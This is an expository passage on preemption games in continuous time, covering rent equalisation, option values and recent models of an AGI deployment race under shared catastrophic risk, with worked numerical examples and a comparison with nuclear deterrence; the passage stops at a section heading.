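# Preemption races in continuous time when every player shares the catastrophe

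## How a race to move first sets its own date

A preemption game is a game of timing in which each player would like to move later but moves early for fear that a rival will move first. Economists built the theory around ordinary business decisions, such as when to adopt a new machine, enter a market or start a research project. In 2025 and 2026 several of them applied it to two developers of artificial intelligence who each decide when to deploy a powerful new capability. The first to deploy gains most of the prize, but if the deployment goes wrong, both suffer the disaster. A disaster that one player's deployment causes and that harms every player is a shared catastrophic externality. In some of the models a larger disaster delays the first deployment, but in others it leaves the date unchanged or even brings it forward.

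All of these models build on a mechanism that does not involve catastrophe and is easier to follow without it. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) examines how the threat of being second affects the date of the first adoption when two firms can each adopt a new technology.

### Leading, following and moving together

Each firm can adopt once, at any date, and cannot undo it. The cost of adopting falls with time, which is the reason to wait. The firm that adopts first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, restates the model with three functions of the date t at which somebody first adopts: L(t) is the value to the leader, F(t) the value to the follower, and M(t) the value to each firm if both adopt at once. All three are discounted to date zero, so payoffs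 at different dates can be compared directly. They also account for what happens after t, when the follower waits until the cost has fallen far enough to make its own adoption worthwhile and the leader is the only adopter until then.

At early dates, the cost of adopting is so high that following is better than leading. As the cost falls, the leader's payoff L rises above the follower's payoff F and stays above it until the date at which a follower would adopt immediately. Up to that date, moving together is worse than either leading or following.

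A small example shows how the race works. (Its numbers are the author's own and come from no cited paper.) The first firm to move gets 10. The second gets 2 and pays nothing. Moving at date t costs the leader 20e^(−0.2t), which starts at 20 and falls by about 18% a year, and both firms discount the future at 10% a year. So

L(t) = e^(−0.1t) × (10 − 20e^(−0.2t))

F(t) = e^(−0.1t) × 2

The first case is a firm that is sure to move before its rival, for example because the law keeps the rival out until then. Waiting saves on the cost but delays the prize. These two effects balance when 6e^(−0.2t) = 1, at about t = 8.96, and a firm that moves at that date earns 2.72.

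| Date of first move | Value of leading | Value of following |
|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| 4.00 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| 4.58 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 5.00 | 1.60 | 1.21 |
| 6.00 | 2.18 | 1.10 |
| 8.96 | 2.72 | 0.82 |

If the rival can also move at any time and expects the first firm to move at 8.96, it will move a day earlier, because that earns it almost 2.72 while waiting earns 0.82. The first firm anticipates this and plans to move a day before that. The same reasoning applies at date 6, where leading is worth twice as much as following, and at date 5, where the gap is smaller. It stops at about 4.58, where 10 − 20e^(−0.2t) = 2 and the gap closes. Before that date each firm would rather be second, so neither needs to preempt the other. The first move therefore comes at 4.58, and each firm's position is worth about 1.26, whichever of them moves.

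The first move comes when leading and following are worth the same, a condition called rent equalisation. The preemption threshold is the date at which leading first becomes as good as following. The prize is still 10 against 2, but the firms move so early that the extra cost cancels the advantage of being first.

Together the two firms have 2.53 at date 4.58, compared with 3.54 if one of them could safely wait until 8.96, so the race destroys more than a quarter of the value. The firm that would have led loses 1.46, while the firm that would have come second gains 0.45.

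The date of the first move depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. In the example, the leader's expected payoff reaches zero at 3.47, the break-even threshold, which is more than a year before the first move. The firms wait past that date because neither will lead for less than it could get by following. If the second prize were zero, the first move would come at 3.47 and both firms would earn nothing. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000) describes the same limit, in which the second mover gets nothing and someone moves as soon as the payoff is marginally positive. A second prize of 4 would push the first move back to 6.02 and leave each firm with 2.19 (author's calculation).

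In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the leader cannot simply announce a late adoption date and stick to it. The model requires a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating after any history of play. An earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum let firms bind themselves to adoption dates in advance. A rival that adopted a day early then gained only one day alone in the market, because the other firm still adopted on its appointed date. Without that commitment, the firm that loses the race waits for the cost to fall, so adopting a day early gains the rival years alone. Irreversibility matters for the same reason, since an adoption that the leader could cancel would not hold the follower off.

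Rents equalise this neatly with two identical firms, but Fudenberg and Tirole found that the result does not extend to the general case of several firms. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) shows that with two unequal firms, the dangerous phase begins only when both gain from leading, so the date depends on when the weaker firm would gain. Suppose one firm in the example had a cost of 16e^(−0.2t) instead. Its own preemption threshold would be 3.47, but it would have no reason to move until its rival became a threat at 4.58. It would then lead, earn 2.28, and keep the difference (author's calculation).

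### When both firms can wait

Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that a race is not the only equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. Both firms can instead adopt late, at the same date, and this is the best symmetric outcome for them. Joint waiting means that no player moves for now. Each firm compares the value of joint waiting with the most it could get by moving first, so neither moves early if M at the late joint date is at least as high as L at every earlier date.

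The date of first adoption depends largely on the profits firms earn before anyone adopts. A leader that adopts replaces its old profit with a new one and usually reduces its rival's profit too. The larger the old profit, the less a firm gains by adopting alone, and the longer both firms are willing to wait.

Steg's 2015 paper plots the three payoff curves for two sets of parameters, which also determine the dates (author's calculation from Steg's parameters). In both sets, adoption costs 1 at date zero and 8% less each year, and the discount rate is 2%. A firm earns 0.012 a year once both have adopted, and nothing while only its rival has. The sets differ in what a firm earns before either adopts and in what it earns as the sole adopter.

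| | No profit before adoption | Profit of 0.006 a year before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit of a sole adopter | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| First move in a race (value to each firm) | 7.2 (0.283) | 13.1 (0.352) |
| Best date for a firm sure of leading (its value) | 15.0 (0.358) | 22.9 (0.410) |
| Best joint date (value to each firm) | 26.5 (0.283) | 35.2 (0.419) |

In the left-hand column, a pact to wait until 26.5 would collapse because each firm would get 0.283 by keeping it and up to 0.358 by breaking it at 15.0. In the right-hand column, a pact to wait until 35.2 would hold because keeping it yields 0.419, slightly more than the 0.410 a firm could get at most by breaking it. A pact on any other joint date from about 28.0 to 35.2 would also hold.

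The value 0.283 appears twice in the left-hand column because, when the leader's adoption takes nothing from the firm left behind, the best joint outcome is worth exactly F, which is the same at every date until the follower's own adoption date. But L rises above F after the preemption threshold, so a firm always gains by adopting before the joint date (author's derivation from Steg's formulas). In this model, joint late adoption therefore requires that each firm stand to lose something when the other adopts.

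Where both outcomes are equilibria, the theory alone does not determine which one occurs. Fudenberg and Tirole argued that firms would settle on an equilibrium that is better for everyone, and Weeds, who follows them, calls racing in such a case "somewhat irrational". That is reasonable to expect of two firms that understand each other well, but less so where either doubts the other, because a firm that waits alone becomes the follower. Steg's 2016 paper adds equilibria that Fudenberg and Tirole had missed, which lie between the race and the pact. In these, the firms still aim for a late joint date, but from some earlier moment each believes that the other may adopt in the next instant with a small probability. The risk of becoming the follower exactly offsets the rise in L, and the firms' payoffs fall to what leading was worth when the doubt began.

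### Why continuous time needs care

The undercutting argument relied on dividing time into days. In continuous time, there is no last moment before 4.58, which makes it hard to say what the firms are planning to do.

Suppose one firm plans to move at exactly 4.58 and the other plans to stay out. The first firm would do better to wait, because the value of leading is rising at that date by about 0.89 a year. It moves on time only if it would lose the lead by waiting. If the other firm also plans to move at exactly 4.58, they move together, which is the worst outcome for both. The remaining possibility is that the other firm moves at random soon afterwards, at a rate high enough to deter the first from waiting. That rate is L′(t) divided by L(t) − F(t), which is the gain from waiting an instant divided by the loss from being beaten. The denominator goes to zero near the threshold. In the example,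 the rate is close to 0.875 divided by the time elapsed since 4.58 (author's calculation), which makes the rival certain to move at 4.58 itself, so the firms again move together. Steg gives the general proof, and *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) finds that the rate also grows without bound at the edge of the preemption phase when payoffs are random.

Fudenberg and Tirole explained the difficulty with the grab-the-dollar game, which *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) also describes. A dollar lies between two players, and in each period either may grab it. A player who grabs alone gets 1 and the other gets 0; if both grab, both lose 1. The game continues until somebody grabs. If a player expects the other to grab with probability q, grabbing yields (1 − q) − q and waiting yields 0, so the player is indifferent when q is one half. In the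 only symmetric equilibrium, each player grabs with probability one half in every period, and the expected payoff is zero.

As the periods get shorter, the players still grab with probability one half in each, so the game ends almost at once. In the limit, an ordinary strategy can specify only that both players move at time zero with certainty. This implies that they collide and each lose 1, even though their average payoff is zero in every version with periods, however short. The payoffs differ because the move to continuous time loses the information about who grabbed first.

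Fudenberg and Tirole restored it by enlarging the set of strategies. Besides a distribution over dates, each firm has an intensity α(t), which one can read as the probability of moving in each of an unlimited number of rounds that all take place at the instant t. The intensity that leaves the rival indifferent is

α(t) = (L(t) − F(t)) / (L(t) − M(t))

Suppose, in the example, that two firms that move together each pay the full cost and collect only 2. Then α(t) = 1 − 2.5e^(−0.2t), which is zero at 4.58, about 0.08 at date 5 and about 0.25 at date 6. If the firms play such rounds until one of them moves, the chance that they collide is α/(2 − α). At date 5 this is about 4%, and otherwise each firm is equally likely to move alone. At the threshold, α is zero, so there is no risk of collision and each firm leads with probability one half (author's calculation). In the grab-the-dollar game, where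 α is one half, the chance of a collision is one in three.

There is good support for this approach. Steg (2016) restricts the adoption dates to a grid and shows that the game then has exactly one symmetric subgame-perfect equilibrium. As the grid gets finer, the outcomes converge to the ones Fudenberg and Tirole proposed, in which adoption happens at the threshold and not before, and each firm is equally likely to go first. The grid games also have other equilibria, including some in which the firms take turns being ready to move, and these need not converge. Laraki and colleagues keep ordinary strategies and relax the definition of equilibrium instead. They prove that for any positive amount, however small, every two-player timing game of their kind has strategies from which neither player can gain more than that amount by deviating. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games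 and Probability*, extends continuous time itself so that players can react to each other within an instant, and applies the result to questions that the 1985 paper left open.

Ordinary strategies are enough for some races. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that decide when to stop advancing a dangerous technology. A firm that stops just before or after its rival gets almost the same payoff as if they had stopped together, so the model doesn't have to prevent them from stopping at the same time.

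### When the prize is uncertain

The analysis so far assumes that everyone knows how costs and prizes will develop. Most real prizes fluctuate, which gives firms another reason to wait. A firm that can invest now or later, but cannot reverse the investment, holds something like a financial option. By waiting, it can invest if the prize grows and keep its money if the prize shrinks. It should therefore wait until investing is more than barely profitable, and the more the prize fluctuates, the longer it should wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping this choice open the option value of waiting.

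Weeds models both the option to wait and the risk that a rival will take it away. Two firms may each pay K to start researching the same patent, whose value grows at an average rate μ with random fluctuations. Once a firm has invested, it makes the discovery with a constant hazard rate h. A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The event here is a discovery, while in models of catastrophe it is the disaster. The first firm to make the discovery wins the whole patent.

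A single firm with no rival invests when the patent's value reaches

β/(β − 1) × (r + h − μ)/h × K

where r is the interest rate. The part after the first multiplication sign is the value at which the project just breaks even. The fraction in front is the mark-up for giving up the option. The number β exceeds one and falls towards one as volatility rises, so the mark-up can become very large.

With two firms, the rival's hazard rate has opposing effects on when the follower invests. The leader may already have won, which makes second place less valuable and delays the follower. But the patent may be gone if the follower waits, so it also has a reason to invest sooner. A leader therefore cannot count on a long head start. Weeds determines the outcome with the test from the section on joint waiting, using the patent's value in place of the date. If leading is ever worth more than joint waiting,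 the race is the only outcome. One firm invests at the preemption threshold, where leading and following are worth the same, and the other invests later. If leading is never worth more, the race is still an equilibrium, but so is joint investment at a much higher patent value.

Putting numbers into Weeds's formulas gives a sense of the sizes involved (author's calculation). The interest rate is 5%, there is no drift, and each firm has a hazard rate of 20% a year. Patent values are in multiples of K.

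| Patent value at which ... | Volatility 20% | Volatility 50% |
|---|---|---|
| a firm with no rival breaks even | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| a firm with no rival invests | 2.33 | 5.33 |
| the leader in a race invests | 1.31 | 1.73 |
| the follower in a race invests | 2.98 | 4.50 |
| both would invest under the best joint plan | 4.19 | 9.60 |
| **Is the joint plan an equilibrium?** | No | Yes |

At low volatility, competition wipes out almost all the option value. A firm without a rival would wait until the patent was worth 2.33 times the cost of investing, but in a race the first firm invests at 1.31 times, barely above break-even. At high volatility a race is still possible, and two firms that expected one would start at 1.73 times, but neither gains by starting it. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who keep together at a moderate pace until somebody breaks away near the end. The firms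 have no existing profits to protect, but a patent race would cut short the valuable option to wait that each of them holds.

At 9.60 both firms invest far later than a single firm would, so rivalry can increase delay. Weeds shows that the delay can also be longer than is best for the firms themselves. If the two firms were run as one, they would start the first project before the best date for starting both together and keep the second in reserve, but as rivals each holds back for fear of setting off the race.

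Other option games produce different mixes of early and delayed investment. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, firms can add capacity repeatedly in a growing market. When demand is very volatile, or grows nearly as fast as the risk-free interest rate, the only equilibrium is joint adoption at the socially optimal date. In Huisman and Kort's *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (2003), better technologies arrive over time, so a firm must choose what to adopt as well as when. The outcomes range from preemption to a second-mover advantage. In Steven Grenadier's work on real estate, which Weeds reviews, joint investment can occur only if initial demand is high, and even then developers may not choose the best time for it.

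Uncertainty adds a hazard that the 1985 model lacks. In that model, the phase in which leading beats following depends on the date, so it cannot return once it is over. When the prize fluctuates, it can. Steg (2015) points out that two firms waiting for a very good market may rush to invest if the market falls back into the range where each wants to lead. Joint waiting is safe from this only where joint investment would still be the better plan after such a fall. Private information about rivals would change the analysis again, since all of the models above assume that each firm knows the other's costs.

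### Adding a disaster that both players share

In every game so far, a firm that stays out is safe from its rival's failures. A leader can lose what it has spent, and the follower at worst gets nothing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, drops that protection. Let V be the value of the prize, S the follower's share of it, I the leader's cost, p the probability that the deployment is safe and D the damage to each player if it is not. The payoffs become

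L = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

F = SpV − (1 − p)D

Both payoffs include the expected damage (1 − p)D, so following can now be worth less than zero. In the ordinary race, the follower's payoff kept the first move from coming before the leader broke even. A large enough D removes that limit, so Tan's preemption threshold can lie below the break-even threshold. Fudenberg and Koh instead model the shared loss as a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, with a hazard rate that depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. The danger in their model comes from developing the technology, so it is present while both firms are still advancing, whereas in Tan's model it comes from deployment and neither player bears any of it until one deploys.

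## The case that a shared catastrophe does not slow the race

Tan argues that the prize value at which two rivals will deploy a dangerous technology does not depend on the size of the disaster they both risk. The paper appeared in December 2025 and was revised in May 2026. With the United States and China in mind, Tan models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Both states know the chance of failure, both would suffer from it, and each chooses whatever gives it the higher expected payoff.

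### Where the three thresholds come from

Safety takes time in Tan's model. If the players have worked on it until date t, the probability that a deployment is safe is

p(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the speed of learning. A system deployed at date zero is certain to fail. After that the chance of failure shrinks by the same proportion every year, about 9.5% if λ is 0.1, and never quite reaches zero. Time until deployment and time spent on safety research are the same thing here, so waiting always makes the technology safer.

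This p(t) replaces p in the payoffs L and F above, where V is the prize, S is the follower's share of it, I is the leader's cost, and D is the damage to each player if the deployment fails.

The preemption threshold is the prize value at which L equals F. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss, (1 − p)D, so it disappears when one subtracts F from L:

L − F = (1 − 2S)pV − I

This difference is zero when

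V = I / ((1 − 2S)p)

The cost of ruin, D, does not appear in the answer. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

The break-even threshold, which Tan calls the survival threshold, is the prize value at which the leader's own payoff is zero. Here the comparison is with nothing at all, so D stays in:

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p)

The last threshold belongs to a social planner, an imaginary authority that adds up the payoffs of both players. The planner counts the prize once, since it doesn't matter who holds it, but counts the disaster twice because both players suffer it. The joint payoff is pV − 2(1 − p)D − I, which reaches zero when

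V = (I + 2(1 − p)D) / p

Suppose that deploying costs 1, the chance of safety is 0.8 and the follower gets no share of the prize. (The numbers are the author's own, put into Tan's formulas.)

| Prize value at which ... | D = 0 | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| leading becomes as good as following | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| the leader breaks even | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| the two players together break even | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |

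Without a disaster, the three thresholds coincide. With D = 10 they separate, and for prizes between 1.25 and 3.75 each player would rather lead than follow, even though the leader expects to lose. Tan calls this range the suicide region. At a prize of 3, for instance, leading is worth −0.6 and following −2, so a player that expects its rival to deploy will deploy first, knowing that it would be better off if neither did.

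Doubling D lowers the payoffs from leading and following by the same amount. At a prize of 3, leading is now worth −2.6 and following −4, so the advantage of leading is still 1.4. The preemption threshold stays at 1.25, but the suicide region now extends up to 6.25. A larger disaster therefore widens the range of prizes at which players deploy even though deployment is a losing move.

The planner in this model counts only the two racing states. If the disaster also harmed other countries, a planner that counted them too would wait for a still larger prize.

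### Why the cost of ruin drops out

As Tan notes, a player whose rival is about to deploy gains no immunity by waiting. It runs the same risk of ruin whether it leads or follows, so it only has to compare the prize with the cost of deploying.

The cancellation does not require the players to be alike, although Tan attributes it to the symmetry of the payoffs and leaves the case of unequal losses to future research. Suppose ruin would mean a loss of 10 for one player and 1,000 for the other. Each player subtracts its own loss from both of its payoffs, so neither loss affects the choice, and both players still have a preemption threshold of 1.25.

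By contrast, the loss may not cancel even when the two players are identical. Suppose that a failure costs 10 to the player whose system fails and 8 to the other. Leading then carries an extra expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the preemption threshold rises to 1.75. If a failure did not harm the other player, the threshold would be 3.75, the same as the break-even threshold. The loss therefore cancels only if each player loses the same amount whoever deploys (author's calculation).

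Tan suggests that the argument covers autonomous weapons, space-based weapons and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. But a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory would usually reach the surrounding population first, so the country doing the research has some private reason to be careful. A misaligned AGI that no country could contain is closer to a fully shared catastrophe. Tan also argues that the result holds with more than two players, because the loss drops out of the comparison between any two of them. This is right as long as the loss does not depend on which of them deploys.

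Tan finds the model consistent with events in 2024 and 2025, when the race between the United States and China sped up while researchers warned of existential risk. This is weak support, since governments that did not believe the warnings would have behaved the same way.

The cancellation also requires that no player can lower the total danger by holding back. This holds in Tan's model because there is only one deployment, and its chance of failure is the same whoever makes it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. But each laboratory's research adds to the hazard, so a laboratory that slows down makes everybody somewhat safer, including itself. Each laboratory therefore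 considers the hazard when choosing its speed, but counts only its own share of the harm.

Even so, the labs in Gan's model race. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Removing the contest for the prize first, with the shared hazard still in place, closes over 90% of this gap in risk. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the shared hazard is removed first, and its average share over both orders is 65%. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, its average share is 44%.

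Gan's results support Tan's view that the prize drives the race, but they are not independent evidence of it. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chose how strongly speed affects the prize so that the model produced that figure. Impatience and the shared hazard explain less than a tenth of the incentive needed to reach it, so the contest has to supply the rest.

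### When the suicide region exists

The suicide region exists only if the preemption threshold is lower than the break-even threshold. Putting the two formulas on either side of an inequality and rearranging gives

D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p))

Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) derives this condition from Tan's payoffs. Any positive D is enough if the follower gets nothing, since S is then zero. If the follower gets a share, the disaster has to reach a certain size, because a player who can gain from second place is slower to preempt.

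Tan's paper gives a different condition, D > (pV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − p). It includes the current value of the prize, V, which cannot affect whether a region exists between two fixed thresholds. If S = 0, the inequality holds exactly when V is below the break-even threshold, but if S is positive, it can also hold when V is above that threshold. Suppose the follower's share, S, is 0.2 and D is 1, with the cost and safety as before. The preemption threshold is 2.08 and the break-even threshold is 1.88, so there is no suicide region. Yet at a prize of 2.08 the right-hand side of Tan's inequality is zero, so D satisfies it. The correct condition requires D to exceed 1.67 (author's calculation).

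The proof that the region grows with D contains a smaller error. Tan defines the region's size as the preemption threshold minus the break-even threshold, which is negative and becomes more so as D rises. Reversing the subtraction gives the correct width and supports Tan's conclusion, since each extra unit of D adds (1 − p)/((1 − S)p) to the width. In the first example that is 0.25, so going from D = 10 to D = 20 widened the region from 2.5 to 5.

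Kapelko's condition also determines whether the race comes too early for the planner. At the preemption threshold L and F are equal, so the joint payoff is twice the leader's payoff, and one is negative whenever the other is. The preemption threshold is therefore below the planner's threshold in the same cases in which it is below break-even (author's derivation). In the example with D = 10, all three thresholds equal 6.25 if the follower's share is 0.4. Tan states without qualification that the race comes too early for the planner, but proves it only for a follower who gets almost nothing. Tan considers that case realistic for AGI, and therefore looks for remedies in sharing the prize or making the leader liable.

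### From prize values to dates

So far the chance of safety has been fixed. In Tan's model, both that chance and the average prize rise with time, so the thresholds can be converted into dates. Suppose the prize grows smoothly as e^(0.2t), or about 22% a year, λ is 0.1 and D is 10. The leader's cost is still 1, and the follower still gets no share of the prize.

| Date of deployment | Prize | Chance of ruin | Value of leading | Value of following |
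|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 2.62 | 62% | −6.18 | −6.18 |
| 6.0 | 3.32 | 55% | −4.99 | −5.49 |
| 8.0 | 4.95 | 45% | −2.77 | −4.49 |
| 10.0 | 7.40 | 37% | 0.00 | −3.68 |
| 11.7 | 10.42 | 31% | 3.10 | −3.10 |

The preemption threshold comes at about 4.8, the break-even threshold at about 10.0 and the planner's threshold at about 11.7 (author's calculation). The payoffs are values at the date of deployment. Discounting them would not change any of the three dates, because it multiplies the payoffs from leading and following by the same factor.

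Both players would prefer deployment to come later. Between years 4.8 and 10.0, the prize almost triples and the chance of ruin falls by two fifths, so the payoffs from leading and following both rise each year. But if both players plan to deploy at year 10.0, one that moves a day earlier gets close to zero while the other gets about −3.7, so they undercut each other as in an ordinary race. The undercutting stops only at year 4.8, when both players expect to lose 6.18 and the technology is more likely to fail than to work.

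If D were 20, the break-even date would move to 11.7 and the planner's date to 13.6. The preemption threshold would stay at 4.8, even if D were a thousand.

In this example, faster progress on safety leads to earlier deployment. If λ doubles to 0.2, every deployment date becomes safer, and the chance of ruin at 4.8 falls from 62% to 38%. But being first with a safer system is also more valuable, so the preemption threshold moves earlier, to about 3.5, where the chance of ruin is 50%. Earlier deployment therefore cancels half of the improvement in safety (author's calculation). A prize that grows faster also leads to earlier deployment, but without making any date safer. With a growth rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and λ at its original 0.1, the threshold is 3.2 and the chance of ruin is 72%.

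### A player who thinks itself safer than its rival

The cancellation fails if the chance of ruin depends on who deploys. Tan considers a player who believes that its own system would be safe with probability p(self) and its rival's with a lower probability p(rival). If the follower gets no share of the prize,

L − F = p(self)V − I + D(p(self) − p(rival))

The last term is what Tan calls the saviour premium. By deploying first the player replaces its rival's more dangerous system with its own, and the larger the disaster, the more this seems to be worth. The preemption threshold becomes

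V = (I − D(p(self) − p(rival))) / p(self)

A larger D now brings deployment forward. The players who take the danger most seriously are the most eager to deploy, if they trust themselves more than they trust their rivals. Tan cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. For players who think this way, a smaller disaster that served as a warning would speed up the race.

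The formula also applies to a player who knows that its own system is the less safe one, though Tan does not pursue this case. That player has a negative premium, so the threat of disaster makes it less willing to preempt. The table shows the preemption threshold for a small difference in safety, with a cost of 1 (author's calculation).

| Own safety, rival's safety | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
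| 0.80, 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.80, 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 0.75, 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

When D is 10, a rival whose risk of catastrophe is five percentage points higher halves the player's preemption threshold. When D is 20, the same difference reduces the threshold to zero, so the player would deploy a system with no value just to keep its rival from deploying. If the rival's risk is five points lower instead, the threshold rises by more than half. If the rival is perfectly safe, coming second carries no danger, and the less safe player's preemption threshold rises to its break-even threshold.

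The outcome of the race depends on whether the players agree about who is safer. If they agree, the safer player has no reason to hurry when the prize reaches 0.63, because its rival would still rather come second. As in Steg's analysis of unequal firms, the danger of preemption begins only when the rival would also want to lead, which happens when the prize reaches 2.00. The safer player then deploys, expecting −1.4 from leading rather than −2.5 from following. With D = 20, this happens at 2.67, so a larger shared disaster does delay the race when the players agree.

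If each player believes it is the safer one, both have a threshold of 0.63 and the race starts sooner than if they thought they were equally safe. At least one of them must be mistaken. Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse, a term from Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. The curse arises when any member of a group can act alone, so the decision falls to whoever judges the action most favourably.

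### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons seem to be a counterexample to Tan's argument. A nuclear war would have been a disaster for both superpowers, and the usual explanation of why neither started one is that both knew this. Tan replies that the choice facing a nuclear power had a different structure. Let p now be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. If a state that waits is safe, waiting is worth zero, and a first strike is worth making only when

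V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p

This is the break-even threshold for a follower with no share. It rises with D, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. With the numbers from the first example, the threshold is 3.75 for D = 10 and 6.25 for D = 20, while in the AGI race it stays at 1.25.

The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) makes the same case by comparing AGI with nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union had attacked by surprise in 1960, enough American submarines and hardened missile silos would have survived to strike back at once. The first state with AGI might instead disable its rival's networks, and with them its ability to retaliate, before the rival knew the race was over. The article concludes that the period in which one side can act with impunity was effectively zero for nuclear weapons and is almost unlimited for AGI. This conclusion depends on the article's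 stated assumption that the race is a strict winner-takes-all game.

That assumption matters, but so does the choice of what to compare. Tan compares striking with a world in which nobody strikes in the nuclear case, but compares deploying with a world in which the rival has deployed in the AGI case. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, kept these two alternatives apart by giving each superpower three possible outcomes: striking first, striking second and no all-out war. He thought that under typical conditions striking first was better than striking second, just as leading beats following in a preemption game. Peace could still hold as long as both sides preferred no war to striking first and neither thought the other too likely to attack.

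Ellsberg measured how likely was too likely. His "critical risk" is the probability of an enemy attack at which a state is indifferent between striking and waiting:

critical risk = (no war − strike first) / (no war − strike second)

The same measure can be applied to Tan's model by replacing striking with deploying and valuing a world without deployment at zero. At a prize of 3 with D = 10, leading is worth −0.6 and following −2, so the critical risk is 0.6/2, or 30%. A player who thinks its rival is less likely than that to deploy will prefer to wait. With the same prize and D = 20, the critical risk rises to 2.6/4, or 65%, so players can be much more suspicious of each other and still prefer to wait (author's calculation). The preemption threshold does not show this effect because it is calculated for a player who is certain that its rival will deploy. At the threshold prize of 1.25, the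 critical risk is 100% whatever the size of D.

Mutual fear could also draw nuclear rivals into a race. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined how a small initial probability of attack might grow as each side came to fear the other's fear, and whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament. The size of the disaster did not guarantee deterrence either. Ellsberg warned that a vulnerable American arsenal would lower the Soviet critical risk, and he recommended submarines, airborne bombers and protected missiles because they could survive an attack without adding much to the power to strike first. He expected unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe to make a Soviet attack more likely, because they would add only slightly to the damage the Soviet Union could expect after attacking but would make being struck first much worse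 for it.

Tan's remaining point is narrower but still serious. Secure second-strike forces kept the advantage of going first small, but if AGI lets the leader disarm the follower, nothing similar will limit that advantage in an AGI race.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that something similar does exist. It predicts that states will sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, because they would be in danger whether the rival lost control of its system or kept it. The expectation of sabotage would then deter states from trying to get ahead, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To test this roughly with Tan's payoffs, suppose that sabotage costs the follower nothing and has probability s of stopping the leader's project after the leader has paid for it but before deployment. The prize and the disaster then become less likely by the same factor, and the preemption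 threshold for a follower with no share becomes I/((1 − s)p). If s = 0.5, the threshold doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. D still cancels, so the risk of losing its investment and the prize deters the leader, but the size of the disaster adds no further deterrence (author's calculation).

### What the thresholds do not determine

Tan models the prize as a value that grows with random fluctuations, as is standard in option models. None of the three thresholds depends on how fast the prize grows or how much it fluctuates, because each comes from comparing payoffs at a single moment. Tan acknowledges this and presents it as a strength, since the results hold for any random process. Each threshold marks the prize value at which deploying now stops being worse than some alternative, but a player may still do better by waiting after the prize passes it.

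For a player without a rival, the option value of waiting makes the difference large. The table applies the mark-up from Weeds's model of patent research to the first example with D = 10 (author's calculation). The chance of safety is held at 0.8, and the calculation assumes a 5% interest rate and no average growth.

| Prize value at which ... | Break-even | Best choice, volatility 20% | Best choice, volatility 50% |
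|---|---|---|---|
| a player with no rival deploys | 3.75 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| the planner deploys | 6.25 | 11.6 | 26.7 |

Including the option to wait therefore strengthens Tan's claim that a race at 1.25 comes too early. At the planner's threshold of 6.25, deployment merely stops doing net harm, and a planner that chose the best moment would wait for roughly two to four times that level.

The option to wait also complicates the claim that players deploy at 1.25. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014) points out that many option models assume one player leads as soon as leading is better than following. This assumption skips two familiar problems of continuous time: what stops the leader from delaying, and what keeps both players from moving at once. Tan compares L with F but gives no strategies that solve these problems. Fudenberg and Tirole's enlarged strategies could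 probably solve them, so this is more a gap in the argument than an error.

Even with such strategies, the players may not have to race as soon as L exceeds F. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* gives an upper limit on what players can expect in any equilibrium that treats them equally. The limit is the most a player could expect by choosing when to stop if stopping at any moment yielded the smaller of L and F. Preemption is unavoidable once the leader's payoff exceeds this limit, but when it is lower, there can be equilibria in which both players hold back. Whether the leader's payoff exceeds the limit in the suicide region depends on what the players have while nobody deploys, which Tan's comparison of leading with following leaves out.

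## The case that fear of a shared disaster can stop the race

Tan compares leading with following, and the shared loss cancels because both players suffer it either way. Before either player races, they can also compare racing with holding back together. The loss counts in full in that comparison because only racing brings the disaster. Several models from 2025 and 2026 start from this second comparison and conclude that a serious enough danger can make restraint the better choice for purely self-interested rivals. Their main results depend on each player seeing immediately what the other is doing, and slow detection or distrust weakens those results.

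### One choice between caution and speed

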